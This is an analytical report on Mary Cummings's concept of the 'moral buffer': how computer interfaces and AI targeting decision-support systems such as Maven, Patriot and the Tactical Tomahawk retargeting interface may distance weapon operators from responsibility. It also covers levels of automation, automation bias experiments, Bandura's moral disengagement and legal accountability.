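# The moral buffer: how computer interfaces can distance weapon operators from what they do

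## How people control weapons through computers

Armed forces carry out many of their attacks through computers. An operator looks at a map on a screen, software marks an object on it as a possible target, and the operator accepts or rejects the target. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated one such system, the Maven Smart System, at a conference held by its maker, Palantir. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes his explanation of how a mark on the map becomes a target: "left click, right click, left click". The software then helps to choose a weapon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports from the same talk that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems for this work and now use one.

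*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) uses the term "moral buffer" for distance that lets people separate themselves morally from the consequences of their actions. An artifact or process, such as a computer interface, can create this distance. An operator who kills through a screen sees marks on a map and clicks on them, and may therefore weigh the killing less carefully or feel less responsible for it. Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the idea after research on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight.

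### Supervisory control and decision support

Engineers call it supervisory control when a person monitors an automated process through a computer and intervenes from time to time, instead of steering it continuously by hand. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a loop between the operator and the task. Sensors, such as a radar or a drone's camera, measure the task and send the measurements to a computer, which turns them into a display. The operator reads the display and enters a command, which the computer translates into instructions for actuators, the parts that do something physical, such as a missile's launcher or fins. The sensors then measure the result.

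The operator does little physically. Cummings and colleagues list typing, pushing buttons and shifting position to see the screen better. The effects may take place far away, so the operator has to build a mental picture of them from voice messages, data links and flat screens, and errors in the display easily carry over into that picture. Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a known problem with "ghosting", in which false targets appear on the operator's screen when several batteries operate close together. The operator has to tell them from real targets through some other channel, if there is time.

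Much of the software inside the loop processes data as well as passing it along. A decision support system filters, ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. Older systems follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from variables such as fuel and speed, where the same input always yields the same answer. Machine learning programs extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data and apply them to new cases. One might use a person's contacts to estimate whether they belong to an armed group and how senior they are. An AI targeting tool is a decision support system that uses machine learning to find, rank or recommend people or objects to attack. Maven and Israel's Lavender and Gospel are well-known examples.

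Some of these systems only collect and present data. Others make forecasts, such as how an adversary will respond to an attack, and some recommend what to do. A single product may do all three. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens the human role in a decision, and they see many instances where it appears to weaken that role.

### From finding a target to assessing the strike

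Before anyone strikes a target, someone has to designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve it. Militaries usually run these steps as a cycle, since the result of one strike affects the choice of the next target.

Suppose an attacker uses Maven, as Klare describes it, to target a radar station. The software combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, and an analyst sees the station as a mark on it. The software can also list the station with others of its type, ranked by strategic importance. Someone compares the entry with other intelligence and passes it on or drops it. An officer approves the target. The software then proposes units, munitions and directions of approach for the attack, and an officer picks a proposal. After the strike, the software can review the damage reports and produce a new list of targets,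 all within minutes.

A person can act through a screen at each of these steps, though the strike is the step most likely to be done without one. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports an example in which the software sends a target over a military data link to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground, who may well also see the target directly, approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. Palantir's representatives also described a more automated arrangement in which an operator approves the target and the software completes the connection from the sensor to the weapon, so nobody has to make a decision after that approval.

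The person who approves a target depends heavily on people who worked on it earlier. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If that is roughly right, most of the work is done before an officer sees a target to accept or reject.

### The ten levels of automation

At each step, the software may do a little of the work or nearly all of it. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale to describe this range. A later book chapter on O'Reilly's website says they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that their paper was not intended to guide designers. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a modified version of the scale in 2000, which runs roughly as follows.

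| Level | What the computer does | Weapon example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action | |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A planning display searches the possible pairings of missiles and missions and leaves the planner a short list |
| 4 | Recommends one option | A program names the unit best placed to hit a radar station, and an officer gives the order |
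| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Patriot in semi-automatic mode launches only after the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Patriot in automatic mode launches unless the operator vetoes within seconds |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | |
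| 10 | Chooses and acts, ignoring the human | An armed vehicle finds and fires on targets, and no person can approve or stop the attack |

The level 10 example is hypothetical, though Cummings and colleagues wrote that industry and universities were developing unmanned systems that could attack without human approval. Cummings and colleagues place human-machine interaction at levels 2 to 6. From level 7 up, a person learns of the action afterwards, if at all.

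At level 5, management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes it in time. An operator who does nothing, whether because they hesitate, look away or are still trying to reach someone by radio, prevents a launch under management by consent but permits one under management by exception. Patriot has both modes, and crews typically leave it in management by exception. Cummings and colleagues put the time for a veto at about 15 seconds, while Cummings puts it at ten.

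The difference between levels 4 and 5 can be small. When a pilot releases a missile at a target that software has already loaded into the aircraft, the attack is formally level 4 because he carries it out himself. But if he only presses one button, he does about as much as an operator who clicks "approve" at level 5.

A single level of automation also seldom describes a whole weapon. Parasuraman and his co-authors divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level. An AI targeting tool might scan drone footage with nobody involved, recommend one munition, and still wait for approval before anything fires. Calling this tool "level 5" describes only its last stage. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted such levels to weapons. He judges each level by how human reasoning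 works under it and asks which levels can keep human control lawful.

### Automation bias

People who work with such systems tend to accept the computer's output without looking for contrary evidence or heeding the evidence they have. Psychologists call this automation bias and divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation gave no alert. For example, a targeting program fails to flag an ambulance parked beside a building, and the operator, who has video of the street, never looks for one. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. This happens if the program labels the ambulance a missile launcher and the operator approves the strike with the video open on the next screen.

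Cummings cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) in which people watched a set of gauges while performing a tracking task. Of 40 subjects, 39 committed errors of commission, even though they could have checked other indications that contradicted the computer. In the same work, people made fewer errors with the aid than without it when it worked reliably. The bias therefore concerns what people do when the computer is wrong, and does not mean that they would do better without one.

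A wrong approval is evidence of automation bias only if the operator had some chance to discover the error. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings and colleagues blame automation bias for the operators' failure to veto, but they also say the 15 seconds operators had to do so was not enough to tell false targets from real ones or friend from foe. It is therefore hard to say how much of the failure came from too much trust in the machine and how much from too little time.

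### Weapons that select targets and tools that advise

American policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the full wording, which explicitly includes weapons that a supervising operator can override. A level 6 weapon can therefore count as autonomous even if a person watches it the whole time. Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit the definition.

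A tool that only advises a person falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Its output may be a list, a score or a mark on a map, and it need not be connected to hardware that could carry out an attack. A person still has to select the target. An operator who clicks on a target that software has found, ranked and displayed has formally selected it, but the definition sets no minimum for how much thought goes into the click. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed continuing disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

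American policy also does not require a person to approve each attack, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials and commentators often cite such a rule. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does require the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by indicating which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, reproduces the passage with comments. The requirements cover both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, for which an operator selects the targets.

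The division of work between people and computers may soon change. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the new text describes a current practice in which humans initiate actions and a possible future one in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. That would be a move from level 5 or below to level 6 or above on the ten-level scale. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

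## The Tomahawk retargeting research behind the idea

The Tomahawk is a long-range cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships and submarines at land targets up to about 1,000 miles away. The Navy used it in the 1991 Gulf War, in Afghanistan and in the invasion of Iraq. For years, planners chose the missile's target before launch, and nobody could change its course afterwards. In the early 2000s the Navy was developing a new version, the Tactical Tomahawk, that an operator could redirect in flight by sending it new GPS data. Cummings helped design an interface for this operator and developed the idea of the moral buffer alongside that work.

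In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain describe the Navy's plans for strikes that could each involve 128 missiles. A strike is a fixed period in which forces launch weapons for a common purpose. The Navy also wanted a missile to be able to loiter, circling until an operator gave it an "emergent" target, one that nobody had located when the missile was launched. An air-defence launcher is a typical example, because its position may stay unknown until it begins to transmit.

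Human control of earlier Tomahawk missiles ended at launch. The Tactical Tomahawk can be redirected in flight, so someone has to follow the missiles, pick one to divert when a target appears, and send the command before that missile has flown too far or burned too much fuel. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* describes this as a system of human control "where none previously existed". Because the job was new, interface designers could not begin as they usually do, by studying people who already did it.

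### Early designs for controlling missiles in flight

Engineers had been outlining such a job for about a decade. *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management* (LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues, 1995) described prototypes from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The operator watches a map on which green means that a missile is behaving as planned, while yellow and red mark problems. The operator does nothing as long as the strike goes well. If a missile fails, the software finds and ranks ways to cover its target, ranking higher those that launch no backup missile, divert few missiles, and take them from low-priority targets.

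The developers worried that an operator might mistake a recommended action on the map for something that had already happened, so they moved the recommendations into separate panels.

They also considered how much the software should do on its own. The prototype already had manual and positive control, and they planned to add two modes with more automation. The last column of the table gives each mode's nearest level on the ten-level scale of automation.

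| Mode | What the software does | What the operator does | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Passes on commands and recommends nothing | Diverts missiles as he or she sees fit | 1 |
| Positive | Recommends actions and waits | Approves an action before anything happens | 5 |
| Passive | Carries out its top recommendation unless someone objects | Overrules it if necessary | 6 |
| Automatic | Keeps re-evaluating the strike and redirecting missiles | Does not intervene | 7 or above |

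LoPresto and colleagues thought passive control might suit a missile that was about to pass the point where its routes to two targets divide, or a high-priority target that had lost its missile. For automatic control they suggested that the software could minimise an error such as

$$E\{\,w(i)\,[PD_E(i) - PD_T(i)]^2\,\}$$

Here *i* is a point that the attacker wants to hit, *PD_E* is the current probability of damaging it, and *PD_T* is the probability that the orders require. The weight *w* is larger for more important points, and *E* denotes an average. The software would redirect missiles to keep the gap between the two probabilities small, especially for important targets. The formula counts only damage to targets, but the laboratory wrote a separate program that estimated the chance of hitting other buildings, so that an operator could choose a heading and dive angle that put those buildings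 at less risk.

### The decision ladder

With Navy funding, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, a systems engineer at the University of Virginia, took up the same question of which parts of retargeting the software should do. They used a decision ladder, a diagram Rasmussen had introduced in 1976 that lays out the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it. Its entries are activities, such as comparing options, and the states of knowledge they produce, such as knowing which missiles have enough fuel. The diagram doesn't specify whether a person or a computer performs each activity.

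The operator analyses the situation on the left side of the ladder, going up, and carries out the decision on the right side, going down. Suppose an enemy air-defence launcher switches on while dozens of Tomahawks are in the air. On the way up, the operator receives an alert, identifies the new target, checks which target each missile is heading for, and works out which missiles have a suitable warhead and could reach the launcher. At the top, the operator compares these missiles. Diverting one may leave its old target standing, so the operator has to predict the outcome of each choice and check it against the aims of the strike, perhaps several times. On the way down, the operator chooses a missile, prepares the commands and sends them.

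People can skip rungs of the ladder. An experienced operator may recognise a situation and go straight to a solution. A superior may also order a particular missile onto a particular target. Cummings and Guerlain note that the operator then no longer makes the decision and only has to carry out the sequence of commands.

They added the idea that automation is another way of skipping rungs. If software does part of the work, a designer can draw the shortcut on the ladder and see which states of knowledge the operator never reaches. With full automation, the computer handles every rung. If the software recommends, say, the three best missiles, the operator goes directly from the alert to the list and may never learn what each choice would sacrifice.

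Operators lose little when software checks 128 missiles for fuel and warheads. The work is tedious, the rules are clear, and nobody needs to remember why a particular missile was out of range. Cummings and Guerlain considered this step suitable for at least level 7 automation, in which the software acts and then informs the operator.

Choosing among the remaining missiles is harder to automate because "best" has no fixed meaning. An intelligence agency might warn that another target will probably appear soon, a reason to keep a certain missile in reserve. Or a missile's communications might be deteriorating. A person can take such things into account as they come up, but the software can only weigh factors its programmers provided for. Cummings and Guerlain therefore advised against automation at level 6 or higher for this decision. They were also wary of level 5, because an operator who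 only confirms the computer's choice has skipped the steps that would show whether it was right, and may accept it even if it is wrong.

This argument concerns what an operator knows, while a moral buffer concerns how an operator relates to the consequences. Ignorance could well contribute to a moral buffer, but an operator may work through every step of a decision and still feel little about the people affected, or accept a recommendation in two seconds and feel awful about it.

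### The experiment with ranked recommendations

The ladder did not settle whether software should recommend a missile at the top. Cummings and Guerlain tested this with a paper drawing of the display before building a working prototype.

The drawing was a grid called the decision matrix, with missiles listed down the side and targets across the top. A shaded cell with a "D" shows where a missile is currently heading. A time in brackets means the missile could switch to that target, and shows how much time is left to decide. An empty cell means it cannot switch. The emergent target has its own red column, so an operator can look down it to see every missile that could be sent to that target.

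In one version of the grid, each candidate in the red column also had a circle beside it, black for the best fit according to the computer and white for a poor one. The algorithm based its ratings on the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and how much longer the missile could loiter.

Seventy engineering students at the University of Virginia trained for about an hour and a half, with six practice sessions. They then took a quiz on the symbols and the grid. Six did too poorly to continue. The other 64 each did two trials about five minutes apart, one with the circles and one without. The experimenters read out a scenario and projected a map of the missiles and targets at the front of the classroom. The student circled a missile on the sheet, and a fellow student timed the decision with a stopwatch.

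In the trial with circles, half of the students received a piece of intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made the recommended missile the wrong choice. The experimenters varied the order of the trials so that practice would not favour one version.

Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001. The F value compares the difference between the conditions with the random variation in the data, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the recommendations had no effect. The effect size, a partial eta squared of .374, means the recommendations accounted for roughly 37 percent of the variation in decision time after setting aside the other effects in the analysis. Cummings and Guerlain do not report average times, so we don't know how many seconds the students saved. Whether the recommendation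 was right or wrong had no significant effect on speed.

The recommendations did not significantly change the students' overall accuracy (p = .222). But among the trials with recommendations, students made significantly more mistakes when the computer was wrong than when it was right (p = .024). Good advice may have helped some students about as much as bad advice harmed others, leaving average accuracy almost unchanged.

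Cummings and Guerlain took the pattern as a sign of automation bias, but added that their test did not establish cause and effect. The problem itself may have been harder for students who faced a wrong recommendation, because they also had an extra piece of intelligence to work into the answer. A fair test of the bias would compare these students with others who received the same intelligence but no circles, and the published comparison does not do this.

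The choice of statistical test is also puzzling. The McNemar test is for paired answers, such as two from the same student, but each student saw the circles in only one trial, so the right and wrong recommendations went to different students. It is not clear which answers the test paired.

Cummings and Guerlain cite an older experiment that made a comparison theirs did not. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested computer advice for pilots dealing with ice during flight. Pilots given accurate advice did better than those given none, and pilots given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, a display should show information but not a recommended action.

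Cummings and Guerlain followed much the same rule. In their working prototype, the software filtered the missiles at level 7 and filled in the grid. The operator then chose among the missiles without any recommendation, which they called level 1. They considered this a cautious start for a new weapon interface and planned to reconsider recommendations after seeing people use the prototype.

Cummings's 2004 conference paper on automation bias describes the experiment differently. There, a separate group of students uses each version, and the versions represent automation levels 3 and 4 instead of 1 and 2. The F value doesn't show which account is right, since 64 people would leave 62 degrees of freedom under either design. The discrepancy matters because, if the same students used both versions, differences in ability between groups cannot explain why they were faster with the circles.

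The disagreement over levels is easier to understand. A grid that shows only the missiles able to reach a target narrows the options, which is level 3 on the scale. Adding circles that mark the best missile raises it to about level 4. Calling the plain grid level 1 means ignoring the filtering and counting only the final choice. Cummings and Guerlain also use the labels loosely. On their scale, recommending the best three missiles is level 4, but they call the ranked circles in the experiment level 2.

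### The working prototype and the chat box

In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, Cummings describes the working prototype, which ran on two screens. The right screen showed the missiles and targets on a map of the terrain, with a time bar for each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The left screen held the decision matrix and a chat box.

The chat box received three types of message: background information that wasn't urgent, reports from the missiles on their position and condition, and action messages. Action messages were the most important and required the operator to do something or answer a superior's question. The chat box was realistic, as Navy ships relied heavily on chat during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officers had trouble keeping up with it, and a military spokesman said managing it was sometimes a "nightmare".

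Cummings tested the prototype with 42 Navy subjects. They monitored missiles during quiet periods and redirected them when targets appeared, following rules of engagement and orders from superiors. Meanwhile, they received questions through the chat box, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time or which missile could reach a given target soonest.

The time a person took to answer the questions measured how much attention the main task left over, and the accuracy of the answers measured how well the person understood the situation. People took longer to reply while retargeting than while monitoring, and they performed worse as the scenarios became more complicated and involved more missiles. The accuracy of their answers did not change significantly with the workload. Cummings suspected that the questions were not sensitive enough, or that the chat box had interfered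 with what it was supposed to measure.

Cummings had reason to suspect the chat box. Subjects were told repeatedly that retargeting came first and that chat was the least important task, yet many answered all their messages while an urgent retargeting problem waited. She classed subjects as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after the alert for a new target. Being chatty correlated with a lower overall score for speed and accuracy (r = -.292, p = .008) and predicted a lower score in a regression that included the experiment's main variables (β = -.218, p = .015).

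The correlation is modest, accounting for about 9 percent of the variation in scores. With one score from each of the 42 people, a correlation of this size would have a p-value of about .06. The reported p-value is smaller, so the analysis presumably used several test sessions per person. If it treated those sessions as independent, it overstated the certainty of the result. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because she had not planned it and looked for the effect only after noticing the behaviour.

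The finding is still useful for anyone designing such a display. The subjects knew which task mattered most but put it off to answer messages on the same screen. Cummings proposed an automated assistant that would sort the messages and hold some back until the operator was less busy. She acknowledged that such systems are hard to design and can create new problems.

Her prototype was a research tool. Meanwhile, the Navy was improving the interface of the actual Tactical Tomahawk control system. *From Legacy C2 Systems Toward Mission-Centered Design* (Kellmeyer and Osga, 2004) describes a "Task Manager" that lists strikes in rows and the steps of each strike in columns, with colours for steps that need attention. Each step can have a different level of automation, ranging from the operator making a plan by hand to the software completing it alone. If the operator is busy, a software draft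 that is about 80 percent effective may go forward unchanged.

Twenty-one American and British operators compared the Task Manager with the earlier menu-based design. While running strikes, they also had to read digital times from cards and work out whether a clock's hands would form an acute or an obtuse angle. With the Task Manager they solved about 60 more of these puzzles on average, nearly twice as many as with the menus. In a separate laboratory evaluation, one operator using a future version of the interface did the planning, execution and missile control that traditionally took four people. Kellmeyer and Osga also argued that steps close to the delivery of a weapon call for speed and a rigid procedure, and that flexibility belongs mainly in planning. Cummings and Guerlain had left the choice of missile to the operator even during a strike, because their test suggested that recommendations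 could promote automation bias and they had little other data.

### From the interface to the moral buffer

Cummings was using the term "moral buffer" by 2003, a year before the magazine article that has it in its title. It appears in *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces* (Cummings, 2003), a paper for an international symposium on technology and society, which takes the Tactical Tomahawk as its case study. She argued that an engineer who designs an interface for a missile that someone can redirect "with the click of a mouse" has to understand the ethical side of the design as well as its usability. She raised the possibility that a user-friendly interface could weaken the controllers' sense of responsibility and autonomy, and that they might then decide faster and without properly considering the consequences.

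The magazine article, *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design (2004)*, appeared that October in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, a journal on the social effects of engineering. It has a broader subject, covering highly autonomous weapons, which need a person only when their goal changes, and swarms of weapons, in which human decision makers are even further from the decision. A Tactical Tomahawk fits the first description well, because it flies by itself and the operator steps in to give it another target.

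Cummings broadened the idea again in an article in the winter 2006 issue of the *Journal of Technology Studies*. The article covers decision support systems in general, including medical ones, and gives the definition of a moral buffer that this report uses. She thanked Deborah Johnson, a professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia, for helping to frame it.

The Tomahawk is still important to Cummings's 2006 argument. Older versions of the missile required months of planning, and their targets could not be changed after launch. Cummings feared that commanders who could redirect a missile in flight might decide to do so in minutes, without that kind of deliberation, particularly if they thought the computer was making the choice.

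Cummings also expected different people to do the job. In older systems a commander decided to fire and a subordinate pushed the button, so the subordinate could plausibly claim to be following orders. Redirecting missiles in flight requires complex judgement, and in her manuscript she predicted that it would fall to educated, highly trained people with the authority to refuse a launch, much as a pilot can decide not to drop a bomb. She thought a moral buffer would affect this group most, which is plausible because a buffer matters more when the operator has a real decision to make. It also means that the students in the paper experiment were a poor stand-in for the people she was worried about.

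None of the Tomahawk experiments measured felt responsibility, meaning how far people regard an outcome as their own doing, or whether a recommendation changed it. The paper experiment recorded time and correct answers. The tests with Navy subjects also measured workload, understanding of the situation and, after the fact, attention to chat. In the 2006 article, Cummings cites her 2004 conference paper for the claim that automation bias is a particular problem under time pressure, but she relies on other people's research for the claim about responsibility.

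The faster decisions are not good evidence of a moral buffer, even though she had warned that one could make people decide more quickly. A display that marks the best option saves work, so people would finish sooner with it even if they cared just as much about the result. The students' mistakes are not good evidence either, because someone who feels fully responsible can still trust a computer too much, and may do so because the stakes are high and the computer seems more reliable.

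The task also left out most of what would make the decision a moral one. The scenario supplied the target, and students only had to choose a missile for it. They did not have to decide whether to attack or judge how many people near the target might die. A wrong answer meant sending the wrong missile, which Cummings and Guerlain describe as a potentially serious error with a million-dollar weapon.

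## What a moral buffer is and what it is not

In her 2006 article, Cummings describes a moral buffer as "a form of distancing and compartmentalization" that lets people distance themselves morally and ethically from their actions. She says this happens through an artifact or process, such as a computer interface or automated recommendations, which adds ambiguity and may reduce accountability and responsibility.

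The artifact or process has to be something outside the person's head. A screen or a ranked list is an artifact, and a rule that a recommendation stands unless someone objects is a process. A soldier who tells himself that the enemy deserves to die is also distancing himself from the killing, but he does it without an external artifact or process, so it isn't a moral buffer. Cummings departs from this limit when she calls "distant punishment", a military phrase for killing from afar, a euphemistic form of moral buffering. If a phrase is enough, nearly anything in military life could be a moral buffer, so it is better to keep the term for interfaces, recommendations and the procedures around them.

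The word "allows" makes the distancing an opportunity, which some people may not take. Read literally, the idea is very hard to refute. If a critic showed that a hundred operators felt fully responsible for what they did, a defender could reply that they could have distanced themselves but chose not to. Testing the idea requires a stronger version, in which the interface makes some people more distant.

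The loss of accountability is only "possible", so a moral buffer can exist without it. It is also unclear what would be lost, because accountability usually means having to explain and answer for a decision to someone else, and an operator's feelings don't change whether there will be an inquiry. Elsewhere in the article Cummings writes of a diminished "sense of accountability", which seems closer to what she means.

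### The link to moral disengagement

Cummings says that a moral buffer is related to, but not the same as, moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off self-censure so that they can do harm. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002), Bandura argues that people normally hold back from cruelty because they expect to condemn themselves for it. This restraint works only when something activates it, so the same person, with the same moral standards, can be considerate in one setting and brutal in another.

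Bandura describes eight mechanisms. Some change how people see the conduct: they justify it, give it a harmless name or compare it with something worse. Some concern the victims, whom people blame or think of as less than human. These five can all work without a computer. An interface is more likely to help with the remaining three:

- *Displacement of responsibility.* People see their actions as coming from an authority. In the experiments Bandura cites, the authority openly accepted responsibility for the harm. Software can't do that, so an operator would have to treat it as an authority without any such assurance.
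- *Diffusion of responsibility.* People divide a task into parts that each seem harmless, and attend to the details of their own part. Someone who only checks coordinates may think about whether the digits match.
- *Disregard of consequences.* People find it easier to cause suffering that they cannot see. Bandura cites an experiment by Tilker (1970) as evidence that even a strong sense of personal responsibility restrains people only weakly when they do not see the harm.

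Cummings writes that moral buffers can be "conduits for moral disengagement". Suppose an operator sees a family's house as a grey square on a map. The buffer is the distance this puts between him and the family. If he uses that distance to avoid condemning himself for a strike he would otherwise think wrong, he is morally disengaged. He might instead think about who is probably inside and refuse to strike.

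Cummings ties moral disengagement to reprehensible conduct, but she doesn't require such conduct for a moral buffer. A buffer could also distance an operator from an attack that is entirely justified.

It is less clear how much the new term adds. Bandura's 2002 paper already mentions remote killing by "computer and laser-controlled systems" as something that makes harm easier. In *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (2017), Bandura writes that much moral disengagement is built into the structure of organisations and does not happen only in the individual's mind. So his theory already allows for outside causes. Cummings's main contribution is to identify one such cause, the design of the interface, which engineers can change.

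### APACHE, the hospital example

Cummings's medical example is the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, or APACHE, a scoring system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended that doctors consult it when considering whether to withdraw life support, but they did not want a "closed loop" in which the score alone would determine the decision. Cummings imagines medical staff saying that it was the computer's decision, not theirs, to turn off the machines.

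The APACHE score is clearly an artifact, but the distance it creates differs from that in a missile strike. A doctor may be standing at the bedside and may have met the patient's family, so the score hides nothing from her. It only lets her regard the death as someone else's decision. A missile operator can have both kinds of distance, because a mark on a map hides the people and a recommendation makes the choice seem already made. Cummings's definition covers APACHE only if people can be distant from a consequence they can see.

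Withdrawing life support may also be the right thing to do. If a doctor feels better about a correct decision because she can point to a score, she is using a moral buffer without doing anything wrong. This might even be good for her, as long as she still decides carefully.

But the excuse is wrong about what a score can do. Cummings notes that people generally regard APACHE as a good predictor for groups but not for individuals. Suppose 95 of every 100 patients with a certain score die. A doctor still has to judge whether a particular patient might be one of the five who live, and whether a 5 percent chance is worth several more weeks of painful treatment.

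Cummings suggests that APACHE could gradually become a moral buffer. Because its recommendations have been accurate, overworked staff rely on it more, until a recommendation becomes a rule of thumb and then the default, "and hence a moral buffer". The last step does not follow, because staff can follow a default every time and still feel that they ended a life. Cummings says only that this could happen, and she doesn't cite a doctor who used the score this way. A researcher could test the idea by asking doctors who had withdrawn life support with and without the score how far they considered the decision their own.

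### Two operators and the same wrong target

Automation bias, or accepting a computer's output too readily, can lead an operator to approve the same target as a moral buffer would. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of software that flags a building as a weapons store because of its size, heat and activity, when the building is actually a shelter for displaced families. Suppose that two operators, Ben and Anna, receive this target on different shifts, along with video of people carrying mattresses inside, and both approve it.

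Ben showed automation bias because he believed the computer. Anna's approval was not automation bias, since she watched the video and thought the computer was probably wrong. She approved its output anyway because she felt that the software and the analysts before her had already made the decision, so she did not regard the approval as her own decision. If the interface helped to give her that feeling, it created a moral buffer.

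A log of Anna's and Ben's clicks might not show the difference between them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they consult it and follow the computer anyway. The log would show if Ben never opened the video, but if he watched it and trusted the software more than his own eyes, his log would look the same as Anna's.

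Researchers would need to know what each of them believed and whose decision each thought it was:

| Evidence | Ben | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, just before approval, of the chance that the building is a weapons store | High | Low |
| Answer to "Who is making this decision?", before anyone knows the result | Probably "I am" | The software, or the people who passed the target on |
| Reaction to learning that the software is often wrong about such buildings | Approves fewer of them | Changes little, since she already doubted it |
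| Reaction to a clear instruction that the decision is hers or his, with no penalty for refusing | Changes little | Refuses more of them |

The last test is the hardest to interpret because, if the instruction also means that operators will have to justify their choices, Ben may start checking more carefully too. Cummings cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people who had to account for their performance in a flight simulation made fewer errors of omission and commission.

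An experiment described by Jovchevski and colleagues is a good model for the estimate. Rosbach and others had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI advice. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with advice, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's, which improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Because the researchers had the experts' independent judgements, they could see when an expert had given up a better answer for the AI's. But they didn't control for the experts' confidence, and an expert who was unsure may have had good reason to defer. Researchers studying moral buffers would also have to find out who the experts thought was making the decision.

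Following a computer despite doubting it isn't enough to show a moral buffer. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider software that predicts reoffending particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Such a judge may know that the decision is his and want protection from blame for that reason. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute such cases to institutional incentives, not automation bias.

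Scharf and Bazzy combine the two problems by defining automation bias as relying too much on automated systems or wrongly blaming them. Ben relied too much on the software, while Anna came closer to blaming it. The difference matters because better information about the software's errors should help Ben but would do little for Anna. Cummings thought training might reduce automation bias, although she noted conflicting evidence. She considered the loss of responsibility a much more difficult and ambiguous problem.

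One person can have both problems, of course. An operator may believe the computer and also feel that it made the decision.

### Felt, moral and legal responsibility

Anna feels little responsibility for the strike because she hardly regards it as her own doing. Whether she is morally responsible depends on other things, mainly what she could control and what she knew or should have known. She could have refused, and she suspected that the building was not a weapons store. She is arguably more to blame than Ben, who thought he was attacking a weapons store, even though he may feel more responsible.

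Ben isn't innocent either if he could have checked. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form of automation bias in such work as a culpable failure to take care, but only if the operator could have reached the contrary evidence in practice. It isn't enough that the evidence was stored somewhere in the system. If Ben had one minute and would have needed an hour to find the video, he did not neglect it.

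An interface can therefore reduce moral responsibility as well, by keeping an operator from knowing what he is attacking or from stopping the attack. Some of the blame then shifts to whoever designed or deployed the interface. The operator is excused because he lacked knowledge or control, so Anna's feeling that the decision was not hers does not by itself excuse her.

The same is largely true in law. Scharf and Bazzy explain that international criminal law holds only humans liable, so an operator cannot shift part of the guilt to software. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge. An operator who hits a shelter after software has labelled it a weapons store intended the strike. For Scharf and Bazzy, the issue is whether relying on the faulty intelligence was a reasonable mistake of fact.

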